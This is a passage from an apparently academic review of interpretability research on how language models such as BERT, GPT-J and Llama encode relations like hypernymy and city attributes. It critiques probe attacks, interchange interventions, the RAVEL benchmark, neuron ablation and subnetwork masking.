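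BERT's average score is 0.381 and RoBERTa's is 0.334, and both models beat 0.071 on all 14 tasks. Davies and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour depends more on the right relations than on spurious associations between words. This doesn't follow, because the table shows that BERT would score 0.381 whether the relation under test had a strong effect, no special effect, or no effect at all. The quantity of interest, the difference *a* − *b*, could lie anywhere between −59 and +33 percentage points.

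The score does limit *b* to a narrow range. Whatever the value of *a*, edits to the other relations must have changed, on average, between 59% and 67% of BERT's top words and between 64% and 72% of RoBERTa's. The researchers chose the limit of 0.1 to avoid indiscriminate damage, but by their own later measure, edits within that limit still replaced most of the answers that should have stayed the same.

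These percentages are hard to reconcile with the March grid, in which the IsA attack reduced BERT's accuracy by only 1.7%. The two measures can differ because a model's wrong answers may change while its right ones stay the same, and the words ranked below a correct answer can change without displacing it. The March figure also describes one attack on one task, whereas the percentages are averages over all of them. Still, the attacks seem mild if judged only by the IsA accuracy figure, but severe if judged by *b*.

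The score also rises as the edits get weaker. With limits below 0.1, which changed only a few answers, *a* and *b* would both be close to zero, and both models would score close to 0.929. An experimenter could therefore make BERT look highly competent just by weakening the attack. Reporting *a* and *b* separately would fix this, as would reporting *a* − *b*, which is zero for any model that reacts equally to every edit.

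### Why BERT scores higher than RoBERTa

BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers that appear among the model's top *k* words, averaged over *k* from 1 to 10. BERT scores 0.3099 and RoBERTa 0.3094. BERT is more accurate on 8 of the 14 tasks and has higher competence on 12.

A difference in off-relation stability would most easily explain this gap of 0.047 between the average scores. If *a* were the same for both models, a difference of 5 percentage points in *b* would account for the whole gap, whereas *a* would have to differ by 66 points if *b* were the same. So RoBERTa is very probably the model whose answers change more easily, whatever the edit targets. The March grid fits this, since RoBERTa lost more accuracy than BERT in both hypernymy tasks. A shift of 0.1 per coordinate may be a larger disturbance for RoBERTa, depending on how long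 its hidden states are and how narrowly its top words outscore the others.

RoBERTa had a higher competence score than BERT on HasSubEvent and MotivatedByGoal, and it was also substantially more accurate on both. Davies and colleagues compared the two models on each task and found that a larger advantage in accuracy tended to come with a larger advantage in competence (rank correlation 0.508, *p* = 0.064). The correlation is moderately strong, but there are only 14 data points, and the *p*-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

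This is the most interesting result in the later versions, because computing the competence score doesn't use the correct answers. Davies and colleagues suggest that the score might help compare models on tasks without labelled answers. That could work even if the score has little to do with relations. When a model gives its first choice a wide lead, an edit of fixed size is less likely to change that choice, and confident choices are also more often correct. Stability and accuracy would then rise together from task to task, with confidence as the common cause. A control with random edits of the same size would settle the matter. If stability under those edits predicted accuracy equally well, the probes would add nothing to the prediction.

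On the poster, Davies and colleagues argue that BERT's intermediate competence means it uses hypernymy and spurious cues together, which would explain why it did well on carefully designed prompts in earlier tests but failed after small changes of wording. This explanation is reasonable and may well be correct, but the score of 0.381 adds little support for it, since a model that relied entirely on spurious cues could get the same score.

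### The limits that the researchers acknowledge

Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the 14 relations as independent when they aren't. HasA and PartOf, for example, often describe the same link from opposite ends: a car has a wheel, and a wheel is part of a car. A model that represented this link would change its HasA answers after a PartOf edit, which would lower its score. They argue that 13 varied relations taken together may still be a fair stand-in for spurious associations. This is plausible for an average over all tasks, but less persuasive for a single task when some of the 13 are closely related to it.

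Davies and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of collateral damage. INLP is mathematically guaranteed to disturb the rest of the state as little as possible. An attack on an unrestricted probe has no such guarantee, so only the limit on the edit's size protects the rest of the state. Canby and colleagues later found a trade-off between changing a property thoroughly and sparing other properties in every method they tested, including these attacks. One remedy that Davies and colleagues propose for future work is to penalise any edit that alters the output of the probes for other relations. This could help a good deal if the probes distinguish between relations, but if they all detect whether a word fits the blank, the penalty would rule out almost every edit that worked.

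Editing only the final layer, where BERT can't undo the damage, also has a drawback. By that point the state at the blank must already contain BERT's choice of word, so an attack could make "device" less likely without affecting an earlier step where BERT used hypernymy. The method isn't limited to the final layer, though. In the March version, Davies and colleagues point out that one could train a probe on the states of several layers together, and so look for the relation before BERT has chosen a word.

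## Changing one fact about an entity and leaving the others alone

The attacks on BERT could weaken hypernymy, but the method did not determine which word should replace "device". A researcher can avoid this problem by borrowing a value from a second item. If they copy only the category of "sparrow" into the model's state for "laser", "A laser is a kind of" should continue with "bird", and "A laser is used for" should continue as before. Most experiments of this type test next-word prediction models on facts about people or cities.

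### A relation as a linear map

To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from its hidden state at "Davis", *s*, to the final-layer state *o* that produces "trumpet". Everything it computes in between amounts to a function, *o* = *F*(*s*), which could be very complicated. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether this function is nearly linear for a given relation. Close to any one subject state *s*₀, it always has a linear approximation:

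*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *W*(*s* − *s*₀) = *Ws* + *b*

*W* is the Jacobian, a table of slopes giving the change in each coordinate of *o* per small change in each coordinate of *s*. The open question is whether one *W* and one *b* work for every subject. The extraction needs no training:

1. Take eight known pairs for the relation, such as musicians and their instruments.
2. For each pair, run the model with the other seven as examples in the prompt, and calculate *W* and *b* at that subject.
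3. Average the eight results.
4. Multiply *W* by a constant *β*, because the averaged slopes understate how far *o* moves from one subject to another. For GPT-J, *β* was 2.25.

The result is a single map for the whole relation, so it is closer to a representation of the relation than an edit to one fact is.

The map for categories, which links "laser" to "device", gave the same first token as GPT-J 85% of the time when applied to new things. GPT-J seems to encode category in much the same way across many things, which one wouldn't expect if it had memorised a separate phrase for each. General word association could still produce this pattern, since things in the same category tend to occur near similar words. The map for company CEOs matched GPT-J only 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. For almost half of the 47 relations, the map matched GPT-J at least 60%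 of the time.

The map also works in reverse. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", the researchers took *o*′ from a run on the guitarist Cat Stevens and added

Δ*s* = *W*†(*o*′ − *o*)

to the state at "Davis". *W*† is a low-rank inverse, meaning that it undoes *W* only along the directions that *W* stretches most. To see why this matters, suppose *W* multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the desired change in *o* is 1 along the first and 0.1 along the second. A full inverse divides by those factors and gives 0.5 and 10, so almost the whole edit goes into the direction that matters least to the relation. A rank-one inverse gives 0.5 and 0. Depending on the relation, the researchers kept between 17 and 243 directions.

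| Relation (GPT-J) | Map matches the model | Edit produces the new object |
|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 88% | 99% |
| Verb and past tense | 95% | 97% |
| Thing and category | 85% | 93% |
| City and country | 44% | 89% |
| President and birth year | 54% | 84% |
| Musician and instrument | 59% | 76% |
| Landmark and country | 36% | 68% |
| Company and CEO | 6% | 31% |
| Person and father | 7% | 28% |
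| Star and constellation | 41% | 27% |

The edit's average success rate was 81%. In the relations that Hernandez and colleagues plotted layer by layer, it worked about as well as replacing the entire state for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens.

These rates somewhat overstate how well the edit works. The researchers chose the layer and number of directions that made the edit work best for each relation, and they checked only the first token of the answer. The names of the 968 fathers in the data begin with only 400 different tokens. According to the researchers' derivation, the edit should also be divided by *β*, but they left out the division because longer edits worked better. Each edit is therefore 2.25 times as long as their best linear approximation implies.

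A bigger limitation is that they didn't measure the effect on other relations. They describe the edited state as an approximation of the second subject's state. If that is literally true, replacing Miles Davis's state with Cat Stevens's will have changed his birthplace as well as his instrument. In one of their examples, GPT-J gave "walked" as the past tense of "close" after an edit, and the simplest explanation is that the edit replaced the verb. The high success rates are good evidence about how GPT-J gets from a subject to an object, but not evidence that one fact can change alone.

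Another experiment by Hernandez and colleagues tests more directly what a model knows. They wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then begin the same sentence again. GPT-J nearly always repeated the falsehood, and its top prediction was correct in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied the relation's map to the hidden states at the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. The words in the prompt favoured "Oslo", so the map was recovering something GPT-J had learned about England beforehand.

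### Swapping part of a hidden state

An interchange intervention takes the new value straight from a run on another input. Replacing the whole state for Paris with the one for Tokyo is the broadest version. A narrower version replaces only the part that lies along chosen directions. If the rows of a matrix *R* are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1, the edited state is

*h*′ = *h*(Paris) − *R*ᵀ*R* *h*(Paris) + *R*ᵀ*R* *h*(Tokyo)

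Suppose the state for Paris is (2, 1), the state for Tokyo is (−1, 2), and the single direction for "country" is (0.6, 0.8). The Paris state extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units in that direction, and the Tokyo state extends 1 unit. The swap subtracts one unit of the direction from the Paris state, which gives (1.4, 0.2). This new state extends as far as Tokyo's in the country direction, and its component in the perpendicular direction is unchanged.

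AlterRep and the probe attacks insert a value that the researcher calculates. An interchange inserts part of a representation that the model produced for a real city, although the model may never produce that part together with the rest of its representation of Paris.

The remaining problem is to find the directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023, learns them from the results of the swap. It starts with random directions, performs the swap on many pairs of prompts, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent so that the second city's country becomes more likely as the answer. The model itself stays fixed. Nothing in this procedure discourages the directions from carrying Tokyo's language as well, so Huang and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

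*L* = *L*(country becomes Japan) + average of *L*(each other attribute keeps its value for Paris)

They call the result multi-task DAS.

### RAVEL

To compare such methods, Huang and colleagues built RAVEL from five types of entity.

| Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|
| 3,552 cities | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| 928 Nobel laureates | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
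| 986 verbs | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person form |
| 563 physical objects | Category, colour, size, texture |
| 799 occupations | Duty, industry, workplace, gender bias |

They tested Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on 2,800 of these entities, using prompts that it answered correctly at least 94% of the time. The second prompt in each pair either asks about an attribute of the other entity or just mentions that entity in a sentence from Wikipedia. Each edit changes one layer at the last token of the entity's name.

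Huang and colleagues calculated three scores. *Cause* is the percentage of questions about the edited attribute to which the model gives the second entity's value. *Iso*, short for isolation, is the percentage of questions about the other attributes to which the model still gives the original value, averaged over those attributes. *Disentangle* is the average of Cause and Iso. They calculated each score twice, once on entities that the method had not seen in training and once on new prompt wordings for familiar entities.

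| What the method swaps | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Directions of greatest variation (PCA), chosen by a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, chosen by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Single coordinates, chosen by training on the swap's results | 52.2 | 49.8 |
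| The same, with multi-task training | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Directions from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions from multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The probe method is a version of R-LACE, and swaps the directions that R-LACE would delete.)

An edit that did nothing would score about 48, because Iso would be around 95 and Cause close to zero. The sparse autoencoder and the probe scored close to this baseline overall, and swapping the whole state scored below it. DAS and its multi-task form did best in both tests, and single coordinates with multi-task training also scored clearly above the baseline in both.

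The averages hide a choice between changing the answer and protecting the others. These are the scores for new cities:

| Attribute edited | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
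| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |

DAS usually changed a city's country as intended, but it also changed most of the city's other attributes. With the extra term in the loss, the edit succeeded less often but mostly left the other attributes unchanged. For most attributes, DAS and its multi-task form worked best with 512 or 2,048 of the hidden state's 4,096 directions. How well the multi-task edit preserved other attributes also depended on the layer. It could change a city's country from about layer 8 on, but its Iso score rose from 50 at layer 8 to 80 at layer 16.

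Iso averages over all the other attributes, so it can be high even when a method fails completely on one of them. A score of 82.7 for country could mean that four attributes never changed and the fifth nearly always did. Huang and colleagues also scored each pair of attributes separately. They found that multi-task DAS could separate language from continent, but could not isolate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods they trained with labels had trouble with the same two pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from Llama 2 as well as from the methods.

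Verbs are a more extreme case. When DAS edited the past tense, the answer changed to the second verb's past tense 92.0% of the time for new verbs, but only 11.9% of the other answers stayed the same. With multi-task training, 88.4% of the other answers stayed the same, but the past tense changed only 1.2% of the time. The first method usually replaced the whole verb, much as "close" seems to have turned into "walk" in GPT-J, while the second changed almost nothing. Their Disentangle scores are 52 and 45, so opposite failures can both produce a score near 50.

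RAVEL also tests a form of hypernymy, with category questions such as whether something is a type of animal. A linear probe could read the category of new objects from Llama 2's states with 90% accuracy. But when the researchers replaced one object's values along the probe method's directions with a second object's, the model adopted the second object's category only 30.6% of the time. The rate was 52.0% with DAS and 49.8% with multi-task DAS. Multi-task DAS also preserved 85.1% of the answers about colour, size and texture, and its rate of changing the category rose to 73.0% on new wordings for familiar objects. So researchers can often change an object's category while keeping its other properties, but an accurate probe does not reliably identify the directions that do this.

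### Years and coordinates

Edits to numbers usually failed in RAVEL. The best method replaced a laureate's birth year with a second laureate's only 2.3% of the time for new laureates, and the best result for familiar laureates in new wordings was 12.3%. Multi-task DAS did better on award years, succeeding 4.0% of the time for new laureates and 27.4% for new wordings.

For new laureates, PCA changed the country of birth 70.0% of the time and the field 78.3% of the time, but the birth year only 2.3% of the time. This was probably not because the year was hard to isolate from other facts, since PCA generally did best when it swapped as much of the state as the researchers allowed. The state they edited, at the last token of the name in layer 7, may not yet contain the year, or later layers may recover it from the rest of the name.

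The 84% success rate for presidents' birth years in GPT-J doesn't contradict this. That test had only 11 presidents left, and the 15 birth years in the data have only 9 different first tokens, so GPT-J could get credit for a wrong year.

Scoring years as right or wrong also ignores how close a wrong answer is. If the target is 1918, 1919 counts as a failure just as 1850 does. Because years have an order, a researcher could push the state further in one direction in steps and check whether the model's answers get steadily later. The researcher could also check award years for side effects, but some change in them would be reasonable because a person born later would usually win later too.

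### Should people in Paris still speak French?

In the example from *SAEBench*, a successful edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the city's language as French. Whether "French" is correct after the edit depends on how the model derives a city's language.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, represents this assumption as a causal diagram. In the diagram, country, continent and language each depend directly on the text of the prompt, and none depends on another. If a model works this way, changing the country has no effect on the language, and "French" is the right answer. But a model could instead derive the language from the country. A perfect edit to the country would then make the model answer "Japanese", and RAVEL would count this as an error.

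Facts about the world don't settle which answer is right, because a city in Japan could be French-speaking, however unlikely. It couldn't be in Europe, so "French" is much easier to defend than "Europe". The expected time zones usually begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so an edit that really changes the continent the model associates with a city should also change the time zone. When DAS edited the continent, the time zone changed 62% of the time.

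Because RAVEL counts all such changes as failures, an edit can lose half its score when the model's other answers change to stay consistent with it. If a model inferred everything that follows from Paris being in Japan, including the continent, language, time zone and approximate coordinates, the edit would get a Cause score of 100 and an Iso score of 0. Its Disentangle score would be 50, about the same as for an edit that did nothing.

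Paris and Zurich would be a better pair of cities. If an edit gives Paris the country of Zurich, the model should answer "Switzerland" for the country, and "French" remains a sensible answer for the language because it is one of Switzerland's languages. If the edit has swapped in everything about Zurich, the language answer will be "German". A model that infers the language from the country might also answer "German", since that is the most common language in Switzerland, but it would at least no longer be odd to expect "French". Geneva would be a worse donor because people there speak French, so even a complete swap would leave the language unchanged.

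### Scores on newer models

MIB tests the edits to country, continent and language on two 2024 models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Half of the questions are about the edited attribute and half about the others. The benchmark lacked a baseline that swaps random directions, which Muratore and Mathis (2026) added in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma-2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

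| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 61 (62) | 50 (51) | 55 (55) |
| The whole hidden state | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Single coordinates | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Directions learned from the model's own answers | 68 (80) | 54 (60) | 59 (64) |
| Directions from DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |

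Random directions score at least 50 because they rarely change the answers that should stay the same. They score higher for continent, probably because there are so few continents that the two cities often share one. At its best layer, DAS closes about 60% of the gap between the random baseline and a perfect score for continent, but only about a third for country and language. The results for Llama-3.1 are similar, with DAS reaching 83, 64 and 70.

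Averaged over layers, sparse autoencoder features score within three points of random directions. The features came from publicly available autoencoders, and Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select among them, so a poor choice of features is a less likely explanation here than it was in the original RAVEL study.

SAEBench reports a much higher score, 0.87 out of 1, for a combination of multi-task DAS and a trained mask. This is not directly comparable with the scores above because SAEBench leaves out coordinates, time zones and years, and keeps only the 500 entities and 90 prompt wordings that the model handles best. SAEBench uses the score as a target for sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders with more features active at once tended to do better on RAVEL, often with over 400 active where 20 to 200 is typical. This is surprising because using few features is meant to keep concepts separate.

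### What a predicted answer adds, and what it costs

Almost any large disturbance can stop a model from answering "France", but very few would make it answer "Japan" instead, since the cities in RAVEL come from 158 countries. General damage therefore can't explain why multi-task DAS produces the second city's country for 65.6% of new cities. The swapped directions must carry information that later layers use to choose a country, and they must carry it in a similar form for many cities.

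This doesn't yet distinguish knowledge from word association. "Tokyo" and "Japan" often occur together, and the swap might transfer everything the model associates with Tokyo. In that case, the model's answer about language should also change to "Japanese", so the questions about language are the most useful check. However, country and language are one of the pairs that multi-task DAS could not separate in Llama 2. The evidence is better for continent and language, where an edit to one can leave the other unchanged.

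The method only works for facts the model already recalls reliably, because the researcher has to know both the old answer and the new one. In RAVEL, this requirement and prompt selection reduced the number of entities from 6,828 to 2,800. The results therefore cover facts the model knows well and provide little evidence about the uncertain cases, in which a model is most likely to be guessing from surface cues.

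DAS also learns its directions from the same outcome that the experiment measures. With 512 directions in 4,096 dimensions, it adjusts about two million numbers until the swap produces "Japan", so success on the training cities means little. Tests on new cities and new wordings are essential. For the language attribute, multi-task DAS had a Cause score of 51.7 on new cities but only 20.0 on new wordings.

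Isolation has no equivalent test. Multi-task DAS is trained to keep a city's language, continent, time zone and coordinates fixed, and the Iso score measures only whether those same attributes stay fixed. An edit could score well and still change the city's river or its most famous building. A simple remedy would be to leave one attribute out of training and use it only for scoring.

Muratore and Mathis reduce the need for known answers. The researcher lists the possible answers and states a rule for how they should change, such as "if the question is about the country, give the second city's country". The targets come from the model's own probabilities for the listed answers. On a multiple-choice task, with the same amount of training, their method worked about as well as DAS with correct labels. On RAVEL it did worse than DAS for every attribute, probably because the model's probabilities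 are too spread out. For continent, the most probable answer on the list was correct for only 43.8% of prompts.

Their approach has an advantage when the model is wrong. They trained directions on school science questions, including ones that Gemma-2 answered incorrectly, and then swapped the directions between questions. In 111 test pairs, Gemma-2 had answered the second question wrongly. The swap transferred that wrong answer 85.9% of the time when the directions were trained on the model's own probabilities, and 72.1% of the time when they were trained on the correct answers. An experiment on what a model represents should transfer the model's belief about a city even if it is mistaken, because an edit trained on labels from an atlas would target something else.

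## Switching off neurons and features tied to one relation

The RAVEL experiments edit what a model holds about one entity, such as which country Paris is in. They reveal little about how the model handles "is located in" as a relation. A model might have units that respond to questions about which country any place is in. If so, switching those units off, a non-targeted edit called ablation, should damage answers even about places that weren't used to find them, without affecting answers about other relations.

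### Neurons for twelve relations

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such units in the versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used 12 relations from the data that Hernandez and colleagues had assembled, including a company's CEO, a landmark's country and a person's father. For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing and made sure that none of them shared a subject with the facts used to find the neurons. The search has five steps:

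1. Turn each fact into a question, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and keep the questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Add four times as many questions about other relations.
3. For each neuron, average its output over the tokens of each question, and sort all the questions by that average.
4. Score the neuron by how close to the top the relation's own questions come.
5. Set the outputs of the 3,000 best-scoring neurons to zero and ask the 50 test questions.

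The score in step 4 is average precision. Each question about the relation has a precision, which is the share of questions from the top of the list down to that one that are about the relation. The score is the average of these shares. For example, if a list has two CEO questions, in first and third place, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. An irrelevant neuron would score about 0.2, since one question in five is about the relation.

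Liu and colleagues searched only the MLPs, and counted each output of an MLP's three weight matrices as a neuron. The 7B model has 835,584 neurons by this count, and the 3,000 they selected are 0.36% of them. Switching off the selected neurons clearly lowered accuracy on the test questions for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons changed little. The selected neurons can't simply have stored the facts used to find them, because the test questions were about other subjects. But accuracy fell to zero in only one case, the country of landmarks in the 13B model.

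The test questions shared their wording with the search questions. Each relation had only one or two English sentence patterns, so a neuron that responds to the word "CEO" would score very well. Switching it off might stop the model from detecting which relation the question is about, while leaving its knowledge of CEOs intact. This possibility fits the hypothesis of Liu and colleagues, who expected the neurons to detect the relation in the text and steer the answer, but it means the neurons may have more to do with reading the question than with storing facts.

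They also translated the questions into five languages. Switching off the neurons found with English questions lowered accuracy in nearly all of these languages, so the neurons must respond to more than English words. In one exception, switching off the 13B model's neurons for a landmark's country eliminated the correct answers in English but not in German.

None of the 12 relations is hypernymy, but the same experiment would be useful for the laser example. If a model answers "device" only because that word often occurs near "laser", switching off the neurons that register "is a kind of" should not change its answer. If the answer does change, those words must have contributed to it, though possibly as part of a memorised phrase.

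### Effects on the other relations

Liu and colleagues then tested every relation with every other relation's neurons switched off. For relation *i* and the neurons of relation *j*, they calculated

accuracy drop = (accuracy on *i* before − accuracy on *i* after) / accuracy on *i* before

A fall from 60% to 45% gives 0.25, and a negative value means the model improved. The table describes some of the more informative cells.

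| Neurons switched off | Relation tested | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | Athlete's position | Large drop | Large drop |
| Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | No large drop | No large drop |
| Star's constellation | Landmark's continent | Drop | Drop |
| Landmark's country | Landmark's continent | Improvement | Drop |
| Company's CEO | Company's headquarters | Small improvement | Small improvement |

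The one-way effect between sport and position makes sense if, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the model has to work out an athlete's sport before it can name a position. In that case, the damage to position reflects how the model derives the answer and doesn't mean the edit was imprecise. Their explanation for constellations and continents, that both involve location, is less convincing because one could find a similar link between almost any two relations.

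They attribute the improvements to interference: neurons for one relation can confuse the model when it answers questions about another. In the 7B model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers rose when they switched off the neurons for any one of five other relations. Small improvements should be treated with caution, though, because there were only 50 test questions. If a model originally got 15 right, one more correct answer counts as an improvement of 6.7%.

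The sets of neurons for different relations also overlap. In the 7B model, the sets for fathers and mothers share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, while two random sets would share about 11. These relations also share many subjects, so some of the shared neurons may respond to particular names. Occupation and sport position have almost no subjects in common, but their sets still share 297 neurons, about 28 times the number expected by chance. However, overlap does not reliably predict whether switching off one relation's neurons will harm answers about another. The sets for a company's CEO and its headquarters overlap extensively, yet switching off the CEO neurons slightly improved the answers about headquarters.

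The effect depends heavily on how many neurons are switched off. In the 7B model, average accuracy on the other relations stayed stable until Liu and colleagues had switched off 3,000 or 10,000 neurons, depending on the relation. Switching off just 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, whereas accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after 50,000. Switching off 50,000 neurons for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero. Like RAVEL's Iso score, an average over 11 other relations can hide a large loss in one, such as athletes' positions.

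Some of the same researchers have since questioned their assumptions in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). They found that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, so a fixed 3,000 can't suit them all. They also found that shared subjects only partly explain the entanglement between relations. The relation between a product and its maker had no strong set of neurons, apparently because it covers too many kinds of product. When they narrowed it to cars, switching off the neurons had a much larger effect. Hypernymy might have the same problem, since it covers things as different as lasers, sparrows and sonnets.

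### Were the random neurons a fair comparison?

Liu and colleagues averaged their control over ten random sets of 3,000 neurons, but they don't describe matching these sets to the relation neurons by layer or activity. Most of the relation neurons are in the middle layers, while a random set would be spread over the whole model. The search also favours neurons whose output rises on the relation's questions, and setting a neuron to zero has no effect if its output is already zero. Switching off the random sets may therefore have disturbed the model less for reasons unrelated to the relation.

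*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of small groups of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, uses better-matched controls. In each comparison, its random neurons come from the same type of weight matrix, and a second control uses neurons with large weights. The study also measures how many random neurons must be removed to do the same damage. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, nearly 10% of all neurons had to be removed before accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks.

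The neurons for other relations are a stronger control than the random sets because they come mostly from the same layers. But constellation neurons are probably less active than CEO neurons on a question about a CEO, so this control doesn't match the neurons' activity. One could match it by choosing neurons from the same layers that are as active as the CEO neurons on CEO questions, but that are equally active on questions about everything else.

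### Adding and removing features for hypernymy

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary for a result. Adding the unit's activity to an input that lacks it tests whether the unit is sufficient to produce that result. The two tests can disagree, for example when two neurons contribute to a score that must reach a threshold to produce the answer.

| Contribution of each neuron | Score with both | Score with one | Is each necessary? | Is each sufficient? |
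|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes | No |

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) ran both tests on synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy and hyponymy (the reverse of hypernymy, as from "dog" to "beagle"). They used Pythia-70M, the smallest GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For each relation they took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put every pair into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B", so the wording couldn't reveal the relation. They also kept the words in the training and test pairs separate, so a probe couldn't succeed just by remembering that "animal" is usually a category.

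They used sparse autoencoders to convert the hidden states into 32,768 features and trained a linear probe to identify the relation. For each relation, they selected the features with the largest probe weights, 296 for the two small models and 256 for Llama 3.1. To test sufficiency, they injected a relation's features into unrelated pairs and counted how many more of those pairs the probe assigned to that relation. To test necessity, they set the features to zero in true pairs and counted how often the probe stopped choosing the correct relation. They also measured the margin, which is the relation's score minus the highest score among the other three relations.

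The table gives the results for Llama 3.1, with standardised margins.

| Relation | Injection: pairs switched to it | Injection: change in margin | Removal: pairs lost | Removal: change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 66% | +2.14 | 24% | −0.35 |
| Antonymy | 79% | +1.88 | 62% | −0.49 |
| Hypernymy | 69% | +3.07 | 35% | −0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 75% | +2.97 | 41% | −0.94 |

The effects were much weaker in the small models. Injection switched at most 25% of pairs in Pythia and 9% in GPT-2, and removal caused the loss of at most 21% in Pythia and 14% in GPT-2.

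All these figures measure the probe's output, and Diera and Scherp make no claim about which words the models would predict. The results therefore don't show that Llama 3.1 uses these features. Switching off random features had less than a tenth of the effect, but this control is weak. The researchers chose features because the probe gave them large weights. Random features mostly have smaller weights, so switching them off was bound to change the probe's output less.

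For hypernymy, injection had a large effect and removal had a small one. Diera and Scherp conclude that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features. Suppose 1,000 features each add 0.01 to the margin of a true pair, for a total of 10. Removing 256 of them leaves 7.44, and the probe still detects hypernymy easily. Adding the same 256 to an unrelated pair raises its margin from −1 to 1.56, which changes the probe's choice. If hyponymy had the same total margin spread evenly over only 300 features, removing 256 would leave about 1.5.

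There are at least two possible explanations besides redundancy. "Dog" and "animal" may activate different features from "walk" and "move", so most of the 256 selected features would be inactive for any given pair and removing them would have no effect. Alternatively, the selected features might indicate both hypernymy and hyponymy, so removing them would lower both scores and leave the margin nearly unchanged. Counting the active features for each pair would test the first explanation, and reporting the hypernymy score on its own would test the second.

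The contrast with hyponymy is also less clear than the margins suggest. The probe lost 35% of hypernymy pairs and 41% of hyponymy pairs, but it could only lose pairs it had originally classified correctly. Probes trained on the full hidden states reached 75% accuracy on hypernymy and 84% on hyponymy. Dividing the losses by these accuracies gives 47% and 49%, although this comparison is rough because the losses and accuracies come from different probes.

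Diera and Scherp see the same asymmetry when they reverse the words in each pair, which turns hypernymy into hyponymy and vice versa. In Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on reversed hypernymy pairs and from 89% to 65% on reversed hyponymy pairs. They interpret this as a weakness in how the model encodes hyponymy. But the correct label for a reversed hyponymy pair is hypernymy, so the 65% could equally mean that the probe has trouble recognising hypernymy.

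### Training a mask to remove chosen facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, chose what to remove by the effect of removing it. They gave each weight in the upper half of GPT-2's layers an on/off switch and trained the switches by gradient descent, leaving the weights themselves unchanged. The loss has four parts:

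*L* = *λ*₁*L*(suppress the target facts) + *λ*₂*L*(keep other facts) + *λ*₃*L*(keep ordinary text) + *λ*₄*L*(remove few weights)

The first part pushes the model towards giving every word in its vocabulary equal probability when it answers a target question. The next two penalise any change in its predictions for other facts and for ordinary text.

Most of the tests involved hypernymy. Bayazit and colleagues took seven sets of 11 to 19 facts from WordNet, such as "A house is a building", and trained masks for each set. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small in perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability the model gives the correct word, so a higher value means a worse prediction.

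| What they removed | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original perplexity) | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Weights chosen by the mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons chosen by the mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The mask over weights damaged the target facts far more than random removal did, and damaged everything else less. The mask over neurons harmed other facts more than removing random neurons did, probably because a single neuron contributes to many kinds of facts. Experiments that switch off whole neurons, like the one on Llama 2, may therefore also harm facts they don't target.

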